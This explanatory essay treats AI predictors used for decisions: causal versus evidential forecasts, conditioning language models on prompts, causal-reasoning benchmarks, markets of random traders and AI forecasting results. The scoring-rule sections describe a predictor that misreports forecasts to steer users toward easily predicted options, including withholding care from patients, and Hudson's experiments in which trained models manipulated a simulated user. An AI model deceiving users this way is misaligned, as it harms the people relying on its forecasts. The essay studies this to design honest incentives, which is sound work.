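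The investor's number comes from *conditioning*, which means keeping only the cases where a launch happened and seeing how they turned out. The owner's number comes from an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes interventions with the *do-operator*, so do(launch) stands for a launch imposed from outside. With *d* for the level of demand:

P(success | launch) = Σ P(*d* | launch) × P(success | launch, *d*) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

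P(success | do(launch)) = Σ P(*d*) × P(success | launch, *d*) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Both lines use the same success rates and differ only in the weights. Seeing a launch raises the probability of strong demand from 50 to 90 per cent, while imposing one leaves it at 50. In a causal diagram, do(launch) deletes only the arrow from demand to launch. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) isolates the difference with a case in which an action and an outcome share a cause but the action does not affect the outcome. For example, firms that expect strong demand might repaint their headquarters. Repainting would then predict higher sales, but ordering a firm to repaint would not increase them.

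The difference can reverse a decision. If a success earns £4 million and a failure loses £6 million, a launch earns an average of £1.4 million at the first probability and loses an average of £1 million at the second.

According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an action counts as an intervention when the agent's own control signal determines it, independently of the usual causes of the variable it sets. The new owner's order meets this condition, but most launches don't, because a sensible firm looks at the market first. Such a firm has full control over whether it launches, but its choice is still evidence about demand, so control alone doesn't make a decision an intervention.

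### Learning from past launches

A predictor learns from records by adjusting its forecasts until they match what happened. If the records list launches and results but not demand, the forecast that fits them best is 74 per cent. More records of the same kind won't correct it, because they would look the same in a world where demand made no difference and every launch, including an imposed one, had a 74 per cent chance of success. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, observations generally cannot guarantee an answer about interventions. It adds that even correct causal assumptions are not enough if the model has the observed frequencies wrong.

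The exogenous-input design takes the user's decision as a separate input. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) sees some advantage in models that take actions this way, but warns that they may still learn spurious correlations if they train only on passively collected data. An experiment in *DoTime* (2026), on artificial time series, supports the warning. It gave the value of an intervention to two forecasting models trained on ordinary data and to one trained on simulated interventions. It then compared how often each model predicted the direction of the outcome correctly under intervention and under ordinary observation. The difference was −0.01 for both of the ordinary models and +0.08 for the third, well outside its margin of error. Training on interventions therefore led a model to treat the two conditions differently, which supplying the value alone did not, but one of the ordinary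 models was still the most accurate of the three under intervention.

A predictor can reach the right number with a causal model. If the records include demand, and the predictor has the correct causal diagram, it can work out the success rate at each level of demand and average the rates, weighted by how common each level is. This goes wrong if the records leave out something else that affects both launches and sales, such as a rumour about a competitor that only the firms had heard.

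Randomised decisions remove the need for a diagram. If firms toss a coin to decide whether to launch, those that launch face strong demand half the time, just as firms in general do, and about half of them succeed. Firms seldom want to decide this way, though a large one might for minor products or in a few towns.

The user can also enter the reasons for the decision. Suppose a survey comes back good in 90 per cent of strong cases and 10 per cent of weak ones, and firms launch exactly when it is good. This produces the same launch rates as before. A firm with a good survey should expect a launch to succeed 74 per cent of the time, one with a bad survey 26 per cent, and one with no survey 50 per cent. Once the predictor has the survey result, the launch adds no further information. This suits the exogenous-input design rather well, because the user reports the reasons and the predictor doesn't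 have to model how the user thinks. But the reasons have to be complete. If the owner also has a hunch that has often been right, and leaves it out, her launch is still evidence of the hunch. The records may also lack suitable cases. In this example nobody ever launched after a bad survey, so the 26 per cent depends on assumptions about what would have happened.

A model can mistake its own choices for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives the example of a game in which a player opens one of two boxes and finds either a prize or a frog. A model that has learned from players who knew where the prize was may pick a box at random and then treat its own pick as a sign that the prize is inside. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, attributes the error to mixing data the model generated with data from outside it. The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, so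 that it learns from their effects but not from having taken them. A firm that asks an AI system to write a launch plan and then forecast the plan's success could run into the same problem if the system treats the plan as the work of someone who knew the market.

### Prompts as evidence

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out a plan for using language models safely as predictors. They suggested thinking of a language model as predicting what a set of cameras will show, where the "cameras" are the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt serves as evidence that a certain piece of text has appeared. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts what comes next.

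This inference runs backwards in time as well as forwards. Learning that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure is there today. Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model that is told he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he went home to his family. With detailed information, it might instead infer an earthquake, because he grew up in the Bay Area. In both cases the model has to infer a reason for the move, and that reason affects its other predictions.

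A user who wants to compare options does not want the model to treat a supposed decision as evidence about the circumstances that led to it. If a notoriously cautious firm enters "we launch next month", a well-informed model that does this may infer that the firm has seen excellent figures, and forecast accordingly. The firm may have seen no such figures and only want to know what would happen if it launched. The more out of character an option is, the more unusual the circumstances the model has to infer to explain it, and a firm is most likely to need help with such options.

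Hubinger and colleagues, however, consider this sort of inference useful. They want to choose text that implies favourable circumstances, such as human researchers having made good progress, and read the results. Their main worry is that an implausible prompt will imply the wrong circumstances. If the prompt shows a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, published a year from now, the most likely explanation may be that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate the reader.

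Hubinger and colleagues run into the difference between supposing and learning when they try to keep a forecast from changing the events it describes. They could ask the model what would happen if nobody looked at the forecast, but people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so learning that they had done so would suggest that something strange was going on. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose that people commit in advance to letting a random number generator decide whether they look, and that the prompt state which number came up. The number should be evidence of nothing else, which makes conditioning on it nearly as good as an intervention. They are still not fully satisfied, because the model might assign some probability to an AI having tampered with the generator.

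### Testing language models

CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from 2023, asks language models about observations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened had something been different). Each question supplies the causal structure and the probabilities. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, wanted to know whether models answer from this information or from what they already associate with words like "smoking" and "cancer". They took 1,500 of the questions and replaced the names of the variables with labels such as X₁ and X₂, which changes nothing about the right answer. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, scored as follows on average:

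| Type of question | Original names | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The fall was largest for questions about whether one thing has an average effect on another, from 72.0 to 61.3 per cent. It reached 21.3 points for interventional questions about vaccines, a subject the models' training data would have covered heavily. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points on interventional questions, so size did not help much. Accuracy on observational questions held steady, but it was already close to chance and had little room to fall, so it is weak evidence for Yu and Zhou's view that the labels didn't simply make everything harder.

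The main test also required an immediate yes or no, which makes a calculation like the one for the launch hard to do. Yu and Zhou report that prompting for step-by-step causal reasoning did not recover the lost accuracy and produced more unusable answers. None of the fourteen models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which reviews other people's results and reports no new test, finds that models that reason at length before answering narrowed the gap between observational and interventional questions from 2024 to 2026. It reports that researchers still usually interpret this as better imitation of causal language, because performance drops sharply when the variables are renamed or the causal structures are unfamiliar.

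A firm's question is harder than CLadder's in one respect, because nobody gives the predictor the correct diagram. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder has no questions about whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. A predictor given only the record of launches should answer that the record is not enough to determine whether an imposed launch would do as well.

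Gui and Toubia (2023, revised 2025) studied the situation closest to the firm's in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They used language models to simulate shoppers and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 products. Changing the price in the prompt also changed unstated conditions that should have stayed constant, which could lead to implausible estimates of demand. For instance, a simulated shopper might take a high price as a sign that similar products are expensive too. Stating those conditions can help, but it makes them unnaturally prominent in the simulated shopper's decision. Telling the model how the experiment worked was more successful, and improved results for every model they tested. This suggests that it may help users of a predictor to say how the price came to change. "We set the price by lottery" gives the model less reason to infer other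 changes than "the price is £12" does, but a user should say it only if the hypothetical price really is set by lottery.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Even a predictor that models interventions correctly needs an incentive to report its true estimates. Suppose an imposed launch would have a 50 per cent chance of success, and waiting a year before launching would have a 25 per cent chance. The firm asks for both forecasts, takes the option with the higher forecast and scores the predictor on the result. It uses the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so scores nearer zero are better.

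If the predictor reports both numbers honestly, the firm launches now and the expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it falsely reports 20 per cent for launching now, the firm waits. The predictor is then scored only on its honest forecast for waiting, and its expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56. The false report scores better because the outcome of waiting is easier to predict than the outcome of launching now, and the firm never finds out what an immediate launch would have done.

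Othman and Sandholm, who devised the example with these probabilities, proved that the problem extends beyond the logarithmic rule. If the user always takes the option that looks best, no *symmetric* scoring rule can reliably secure honesty from a single predictor. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike and ignores which ones the user prefers. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or 20 per cent if they receive extra care. A predictor designed only to maximise its score does best by reporting a 90 per cent risk without the care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the 90 per cent forecast turns out to be accurate.

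A predictor fitted only to historical data has had no chance to improve its score by telling such lies. Hudson thinks the behaviour could still emerge if a system searches for the answer with the highest expected score, or if competition between systems favours those that score well. To tell such a lie, a system would also need at least a simple model of how the user will react to each forecast.

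Economists and computer scientists met the same problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and the markets for all other actions are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. If she corrects only the forecast for solar, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she is rewarded for correcting its forecast.

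Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for every forecast only if every action has some chance of being chosen. They also show how to do it. Start with a *strictly proper* score *s*, one that is highest on average only for an honest forecast when the forecast can't affect events. Then divide it by the probability of the action taken:

score = *s*(forecast for *a*, outcome) / P(choosing *a*)

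If the firm has a 99 per cent chance of launching and a 1 per cent chance of waiting, a forecast about waiting counts only one time in a hundred but is then given a hundred times the weight, so on average each forecast matters as much as if the firm had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be marked unless every question has some chance of being marked and the less likely ones carry more weight.

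Random choice would also solve the problem of the 74 per cent, since a launch decided by a coin toss is not evidence about demand. But it still works only if the user is willing to risk a bad option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters need not know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. This doesn't help a firm whose forecasters correctly suspect that it would back out of a bad option.

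Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert to recommend an action and rewarding the expert according to the result, but the rewards then have to reflect what the decision maker wants. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead suggests forecasting something observable that stands in for each action's consequences. For example, a firm choosing between two products could ask forecasters how a consumer panel will rate each one, and show both to the panel whichever it launches. The firm can then score every forecast, although a product that rates well may not sell well.

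### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each on how much better it does than the others. For *n* predictors, predictor *i* receives

S*ᵢ* = *s*(*i*'s forecast) − average of *s*(*j*'s forecast) over the other *n* − 1 predictors

where *s* is an ordinary strictly proper score for the action the user takes. The scores add up to zero. If all the predictors give the same forecasts, each receives exactly zero whichever action the user takes, and none can gain by steering the user towards an easy prediction.

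The user also needs a rule for disagreements between predictors. In Hudson's main version, only the most favourable forecast for each action counts. If one of two predictors in the launch example is honest and the other reports 20 per cent for launching now, the firm uses the honest forecast of 50 per cent and launches. The liar's expected score on the launch is −0.92 against −0.69 for its competitor, so it loses 0.22 by lying. If both predictors report 20 per cent, the firm waits and both receive zero, but either could then gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. A predictor also loses by exaggerating. If it claims that waiting has a 60 per cent chance, the firm waits, and the predictor loses about 0.25 to an honest competitor.

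Hudson's theorem shows that with two or more predictors scored this way, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the user takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the true probabilities. A second theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the incentive. Builders would therefore probably have to introduce such a rule deliberately.

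The main theorem guarantees accuracy only for the action taken. A predictor has no reason to lie about the other actions, but little reason to get them exactly right. If the user randomises, honesty becomes strictly best for every action with some chance of being chosen. The user can leave out any action they would refuse to take, which is a considerable improvement on having to give every disastrous action a small chance. The theorems also assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real ones won't.

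Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose actions with better predicted results. Training rewarded any gain in score that a model made by influencing the user's choice. Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's gains levelled off. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the user's gains kept improving.

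In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model eliminated this behaviour faster than removing the reward for it. When the two forecasts were identical, competition worked about as well as removing the reward. The setup was deliberately simple, and Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex environments, especially with real data.

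These schemes also assume that the user's choice depends only on the forecasts and perhaps on chance. Suppose the firm reads the forecasts, then consults a private survey and launches only when the survey is good. If 74 per cent of those launches succeed, a predictor without access to the survey scores best by forecasting a 74 per cent chance of success. That forecast is honest, but it answers the investor's question rather than the firm's. A good scoring rule doesn't determine which question the predictor answers, so the firm has to give the predictor the survey results before the forecast or commit to ignoring the survey afterwards.

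### When the news matters

Some people think a decision maker should consider what her choice would reveal. The expected-utility formula for comparing the owner's options used "the probability of *s* if she takes option *a*", which can mean P(*s* | *a*) or P(*s* | do(*a*)). *Causal decision theory* uses the probability under intervention. *Evidential decision theory* uses the conditional probability, so it recommends the option she would be happiest to learn she had chosen.

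Defenders of the evidential view have a reply to the launch example, in which the view seems to tell the owner to launch in order to receive good news about demand. They can say that she should condition on everything she knows, including her survey and her own reasons. Once she does, launching gives her no further evidence about demand, and the two theories give the same number. The mistake was to treat her firm as one chosen at random from the records. If she has a hunch with a good track record, she should use it, and a causal decision theorist would agree, because the hunch is the evidence and she has it whether or not she launches.

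The theories are harder to reconcile when the user's choice is linked to someone else's. In the earlier example, a rival runs a copy of the firm's pricing program every night. If the predictor treats the firm's higher price as an intervention on tonight's price alone, it cuts the link between that price and the program, and wrongly predicts that the rival's price will stay the same. If it conditions on the higher price, it correctly predicts that the rival's price will rise too. A causal decision theorist can reach the same prediction by intervening on the program, which changes both prices.

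That repair works only if somebody notices that the two prices have a common source, which the firm can change. It is less clear what to do when the rival has no copy but employs people who reason in similar ways. The firm's decision to raise its price is then evidence that the rival is deciding to do the same, even though neither decision causes the other. An evidential decision theorist counts this evidence in favour of the increase, but a causal decision theorist does not. A predictor that takes the firm's price as an input must either treat it as evidence of the rival's decision or not, even if its designers never considered the question.

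## Predicting markets and the public without modelling minds

The rival in the pricing example is a single large company with good reason to think about what the firm will do next, but most of the people who affect the firm's profit have no such reason. A customer who buys a £12 product doesn't ask how her purchase will influence next month's price, because one purchase among thousands won't influence it. She reacts to the price without trying to outguess the firm, much as a commuter reacts to a new bus fare. The predictor still needs a human model for such people (even a sales curve counts as one), but that model may be much cruder than the one it needs for a rival.

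### Three grades of human model

Human models differ in how much they contain about any particular person:

- An *aggregate regularity* relates totals to circumstances. Examples are a demand curve, which gives total sales at each price, and a count of how many commuters cross a bridge on a wet Monday.
- An *incentive model* describes what people want and what limits them, such as their budgets, and works out what they would do.
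- A *model of individual reasoning* represents how a person gets from beliefs to a choice, including the mistakes made on the way.

Aggregate regularities work because individual differences tend to cancel out in a large group. Suppose each of 10,000 customers has a 30 per cent chance of leaving after a price increase, and each decides independently. On average 3,000 will leave, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46, so the actual number will nearly always be within 100 or so of 3,000. The predictor can't tell whether any given customer will leave, but the firm doesn't need to know. If a firm instead sells to ten supermarket chains, each with the same 30 per cent chance of leaving, the average is three, but one or five would not be surprising, so the firm would want to know something about each chain's buyer.

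The calculation also depends on customers deciding independently. If a newspaper story about the increase would raise everyone's chance of leaving to 50 per cent, the number who leave depends mainly on whether the story appears, and having more customers does not reduce that uncertainty. A pattern in customers' behaviour may also stop holding once the firm changes how it sets prices, for example if customers learn to wait for a regular January sale.

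An incentive model can be simple too. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand falls as prices rise even if consumers choose at random among the things they can afford. A shopper with £60, for example, might be equally likely to buy any quantity within her budget. At £2 each she can afford 30 and buys 15 on average, while at £3 she can afford 20 and buys an average of 10. She has no preferences, so the drop comes entirely from her budget.

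### Traders with no intelligence

Becker's result anticipated a well-known experiment on markets. Sunder (2022) describes its origin in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, he taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Six students were sellers, each with a private cost for every unit, and six were buyers, each with a private value. Nobody knew the overall supply and demand. In theory, the equilibrium price was $82 to $86, and the students' prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

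The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder for one to compete against. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a strategy one line long. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything. When twelve copies traded with one another, they achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software and found many, but correcting them did not change the result.

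Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared two versions of these programs. The constrained version could not buy above its value or sell below its cost, while the unconstrained version could do both. The constraint alone raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains that traders actually achieve, close to 100 per cent. Suppose, for example, that three buyers value a good at $100, $80 and $30, and three sellers have costs of $20, $40 and $90. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of $120. Unconstrained traders may carry on until everyone has traded. The total gain is then $60, half of what was possible, because the third buyer and the third seller traded when they should have stayed out.

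Even constrained traders can make the wrong trades. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit, which one buyer values at $100 and another at $50. Each bids at random up to their own value, and the higher bid wins. The $50 buyer wins a quarter of the time, wasting $50 each time, so the average loss is $12.50. If the second buyer's value were $10, she would waste $90 by winning but would win only 5 per cent of the time. If it were $90, she would win 45 per cent of the time but waste only $10. The average loss is $4.50 in both cases. Sunder explains the high efficiency largely by this trade-off between how often the wrong buyer wins and how much is lost when she does. It comes from the rule that better bids have priority and requires no thought from anyone. With many such rival buyers, he puts the lowest expected efficiency at 75 per cent if only buyers bid, and at 81 per cent in a double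 auction that collects all the bids and asks before matching them.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both main conclusions drawn from the experiment. They show that prices do not really converge when the traders are constrained random programs. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with these programs and 1.70 with people. When they gave the programs a simple way of learning from past bids which offers were likely to succeed, the figure fell to 1.74. A user might therefore be able to predict roughly what a market will achieve overall without any learning in the model, but would need it to predict the price of the next trade.

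Gjerstad and Shachat also object that Gode and Sunder treated the constraint as part of the market's rules. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because its operators don't know that value. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint describes the traders, who refuse to trade at a loss, and that the market's rules alone do not produce efficiency. They seem to be right, but this makes little difference to the safety of a predictor. "People don't knowingly trade at a loss" is a human model, but such a simple one that it would hardly help anyone manipulate them. A more serious obstacle is that the simulation contains every trader's costs and values, which nobody outside a laboratory can simply look up.

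*Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that random traders were also significantly less efficient in a series of connected markets, where one market feeds another, than people were in comparable experiments.

### Random orders on a real exchange

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, applied the idea to the London Stock Exchange, using about six million orders and cancellations for eleven stocks between August 1998 and April 2000. In their model, impatient traders place market orders, which buy or sell at once at the best available price. Patient traders place limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will accept and may have to wait. Both kinds arrive at random, and traders cancel waiting orders at random.

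The model makes a prediction about the *spread*, the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which anyone offers to buy:

average spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^¾), where ε = σδ/μ

Here μ is the rate at which market orders arrive, α the rate at which limit orders arrive in each small range of prices, σ the typical size of an order, and δ the rate of cancellation. The ratio ε compares how many waiting orders are removed by cancellation with how many are removed by trades. If ε starts at 0.1 and the rate of market orders doubles while everything else stays the same, the predicted spread widens by about 56 per cent.

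Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for each stock and compared the predicted spreads with the real ones. The model explained 96 per cent of the variation in spreads between stocks and 76 per cent in how fast prices wandered. It had one free parameter, and they had derived the predictions before looking at the data. Their sample was small, at eleven stocks, but *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) later tested models of this kind on 54 stock-exchange pairs and also found substantial predictive power, especially for heavily traded stocks. More complicated variants did not predict significantly better than a simple one.

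The model takes the rates of order flow as given, and these rates contain much of its information about people. Farmer and colleagues describe this as dividing the problem in two, and say that explaining why the flow of orders varies is the harder half and probably involves behaviour and strategy. Their model also doesn't explain the level of prices or forecast how anything will change over time. They compare it to the ideal gas law, which gives any one of pressure, volume and temperature from the other two. A fund could use the model to estimate trading costs at a given flow of orders. To predict what would happen after it announced that it was selling, the fund would first need a prediction of how traders would change their orders.

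### Learning people from their choices

A predictor can instead learn how individuals choose from many examples of their choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains plain-English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. Their model, Centaur, reads the instructions and what a participant has done so far, then predicts that participant's next choice.

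Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did, which psychologists had mostly designed for particular kinds of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a new subject area. Centaur is a much richer human model than a demand curve, because it adjusts its forecast to each individual as it is given more of their behaviour.

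It is less clear whether Centaur models individual *reasoning*. Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly on the grounds that reproducing people's behaviour indicates some similarity in the underlying mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises several theoretical concerns. One difficulty is that different mechanisms can lead to the same choice. A participant who keeps pressing a button that paid out before may be estimating average rewards or acting from habit, and a model could predict the next press correctly without representing either.

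Which of the two possibilities is true affects some of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for avoiding human models more than others. Their worry about simulated people who might suffer weakens if Centaur gets its answers in a way that has little in common with human thought. That would do little to reduce their worries about manipulation and the loss of an independent audit, which depend mostly on how accurately the system forecasts people.

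The evidence for Centaur comes from experiments, where participants usually face a clear task with a few options. Forecasting how shoppers will respond to a price is messier, as Gui and Toubia found with their simulated shoppers. Their study also shows that a system can imitate one shopper after another to produce a demand curve, which is all the firm would see.

### The skill of AI forecasters in 2026

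Forecasts based on demand curves or models of random traders need plenty of similar past cases. Many questions about elections, firms and governments have few such cases, and AI systems built on language models have improved quickly at forecasting them. These systems usually search the news, collect relevant figures and combine several forecasts into one.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI "bots" with a team of ten professional human forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament so far, where zero would mean equal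 performance:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap almost disappeared between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Nine of the ten individual professionals still outscored every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Results at this level also depend on selecting the bots carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

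The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* had made the same claim for its own system in November 2025. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its statistical adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

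This objection doesn't apply to contests in which people and machines answer the same questions during the same period. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, with other AIs in second and fifth place. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

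These results show that AI systems can forecast human affairs about as well as skilled people can, but they reveal little about which kind of human model the systems use. ForecastBench offers a hint, as its "dataset" questions ask about series of figures such as economic indicators, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern unusual events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May, before any system ranked above them on the market questions. The institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on the dataset questions because these involve looking up data and working out how often things usually happen, which is forecasting from aggregate regularities.

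Metaculus found something similar in the spring. The bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions and lost by an average of 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns against giving these small samples much weight, and it published no separate scores for elections, business or politics. The questions also cover health, space and natural science, so a good overall score does not necessarily mean the bot team is equally good at predicting governments.

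### Whether a network trained on text can stop at aggregates

A cautious firm might ask a language model only for totals, such as next month's sales. This limits what the model reports but not what it represents while working out the answer.

A network trained on human text is likely to learn about individuals even if nobody intends it to, because it is trained to predict the next word and people wrote most of the words. When it continues a customer's letter of complaint, it can predict better by keeping track of what she wants, what she has misunderstood and how angry she is. But complaint letters tend to end with a demand for a refund, and a network could learn that from letters in general without representing anyone's state of mind. Large networks probably do some of both, but how much of each is an empirical question that good forecasting scores can't settle.

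Centaur doesn't settle the question either, because its extra training included millions of individual choices. A more informative test would compare the original Llama, Centaur, and a similar network trained only on the experiments. If the original Llama already predicted individuals well, it had learned a good deal about them from ordinary text. If only Centaur did, most of that ability came from the experiments.

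Researchers could also look for cases where habit and reasoning lead to different forecasts. Suppose a shop that always holds its sale on Saturday moves it to Friday and tells all its regular customers except one. Most of them will come on Friday. A model based only on the group's behaviour would predict that the uninformed customer will too, while a model that tracked his beliefs would predict that he will come on Saturday. The details have to be unfamiliar, because stories about people with mistaken beliefs are common and a network may have memorised how they end. A correct answer would still not show whether the network uses such knowledge when it predicts total sales.

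To find that out, researchers would have to look inside the network. They could train a simple program, called a probe, to read a person's beliefs from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, they could alter the activity so that the network represents the customer as having received the message, and see whether its forecast for him moves from Saturday to Friday. They could then disrupt the same activity while the network forecasts total sales. If the sales forecasts stayed just as accurate, the firm would learn that this question doesn't require the individual model.

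It would not have learned that the system is safe. Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned with what a slightly faulty system could do with its knowledge of people, and a network may have that knowledge without using it to forecast sales. A failed search is also weak evidence, because the probe may have been designed to detect the wrong thing.

An easier approach is to limit what the predictor can learn. A small statistical model fitted to five years of weekly prices and total sales has about 260 rows of data, and can learn almost nothing from them about how any customer thinks. The firm would lose the language model's ability to read the news, so it might miss a change in fashion or a product recall. That loss could be acceptable for a routine price change. The small model would be little use for predicting whether a regulator will block a merger, because there may be few comparable cases and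 the decision depends on a handful of people who will study what the firm has done.

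## When people respond to a policy rule and not to a single action

A small model fitted to five years of prices and sales can forecast how a routine price change will affect sales, as long as customers expect the firm to keep pricing as it has before. The model will go wrong if the firm introduces a regular January sale. The price cut is the same size each year, but once customers learn this policy rule, they put off their December shopping, so the firm sells less at full price than the model predicts.

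The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this problem undermines forecasts of a new government policy's effects. His argument, which economists now call the Lucas critique, is that patterns in public behaviour depend on what people expect of policy, so those patterns change when policy changes.

### A rebate paid once or every year

Suppose a government pays every household £1,000 this year, either as a single payment or with a promise to pay the same amount every year from now on. The action this year is the same in both cases, but a household that plans ahead and can save and borrow at 5 per cent interest will respond very differently.

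In the theory that Lucas uses, such a household spends its *permanent income*, the constant yearly amount that is worth as much as all the income it expects. An expected series of rebates therefore raises its yearly spending by

(1 − β) × (x₀ + βx₁ + β²x₂ + …)

where xₙ is the rebate it expects *n* years from now and β is 1/1.05, today's value of £1 paid next year. If the rebate comes once, only x₀ counts, and spending rises by £1,000 × (1 − 1/1.05), or about £48 a year. The household spends £48 now and saves the other £952, which earns £48 in interest every year afterwards. If it expects £1,000 every year, it can spend the full £1,000 every year.

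Suppose the government has paid several one-off rebates in the past, and picked the years by lottery so that nothing else could explain the change in spending. A predictor trained on this record would correctly learn that each £1,000 of rebate raises yearly spending by £48. It would then forecast £48 for the permanent rebate too, although the true effect is about 21 times as large. The predictor in the earlier product launch example mistook evidence about demand for an effect of launching. This one has learned a real effect, but it holds only while households expect no more rebates.

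Actual households' spending differs less between a one-off and a permanent rebate than the theory implies. Some households, as in CBO's estimates, spend any extra income at once, so they spend the whole £1,000 either way. If half of all households are like this, average spending rises by £524 after a one-off rebate and by £1,000 after a permanent one, so a predictor trained on one-off rebates would still miss nearly half of the effect. Households may also doubt that the government will keep its promise, which would make the difference smaller.

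The government strictly controls this year's rebate, so the rebate is a sound exogenous input. But the forecast also depends on what households believe about later rebates. The predictor therefore has to model people again, specifically what they believe about its user, the government.

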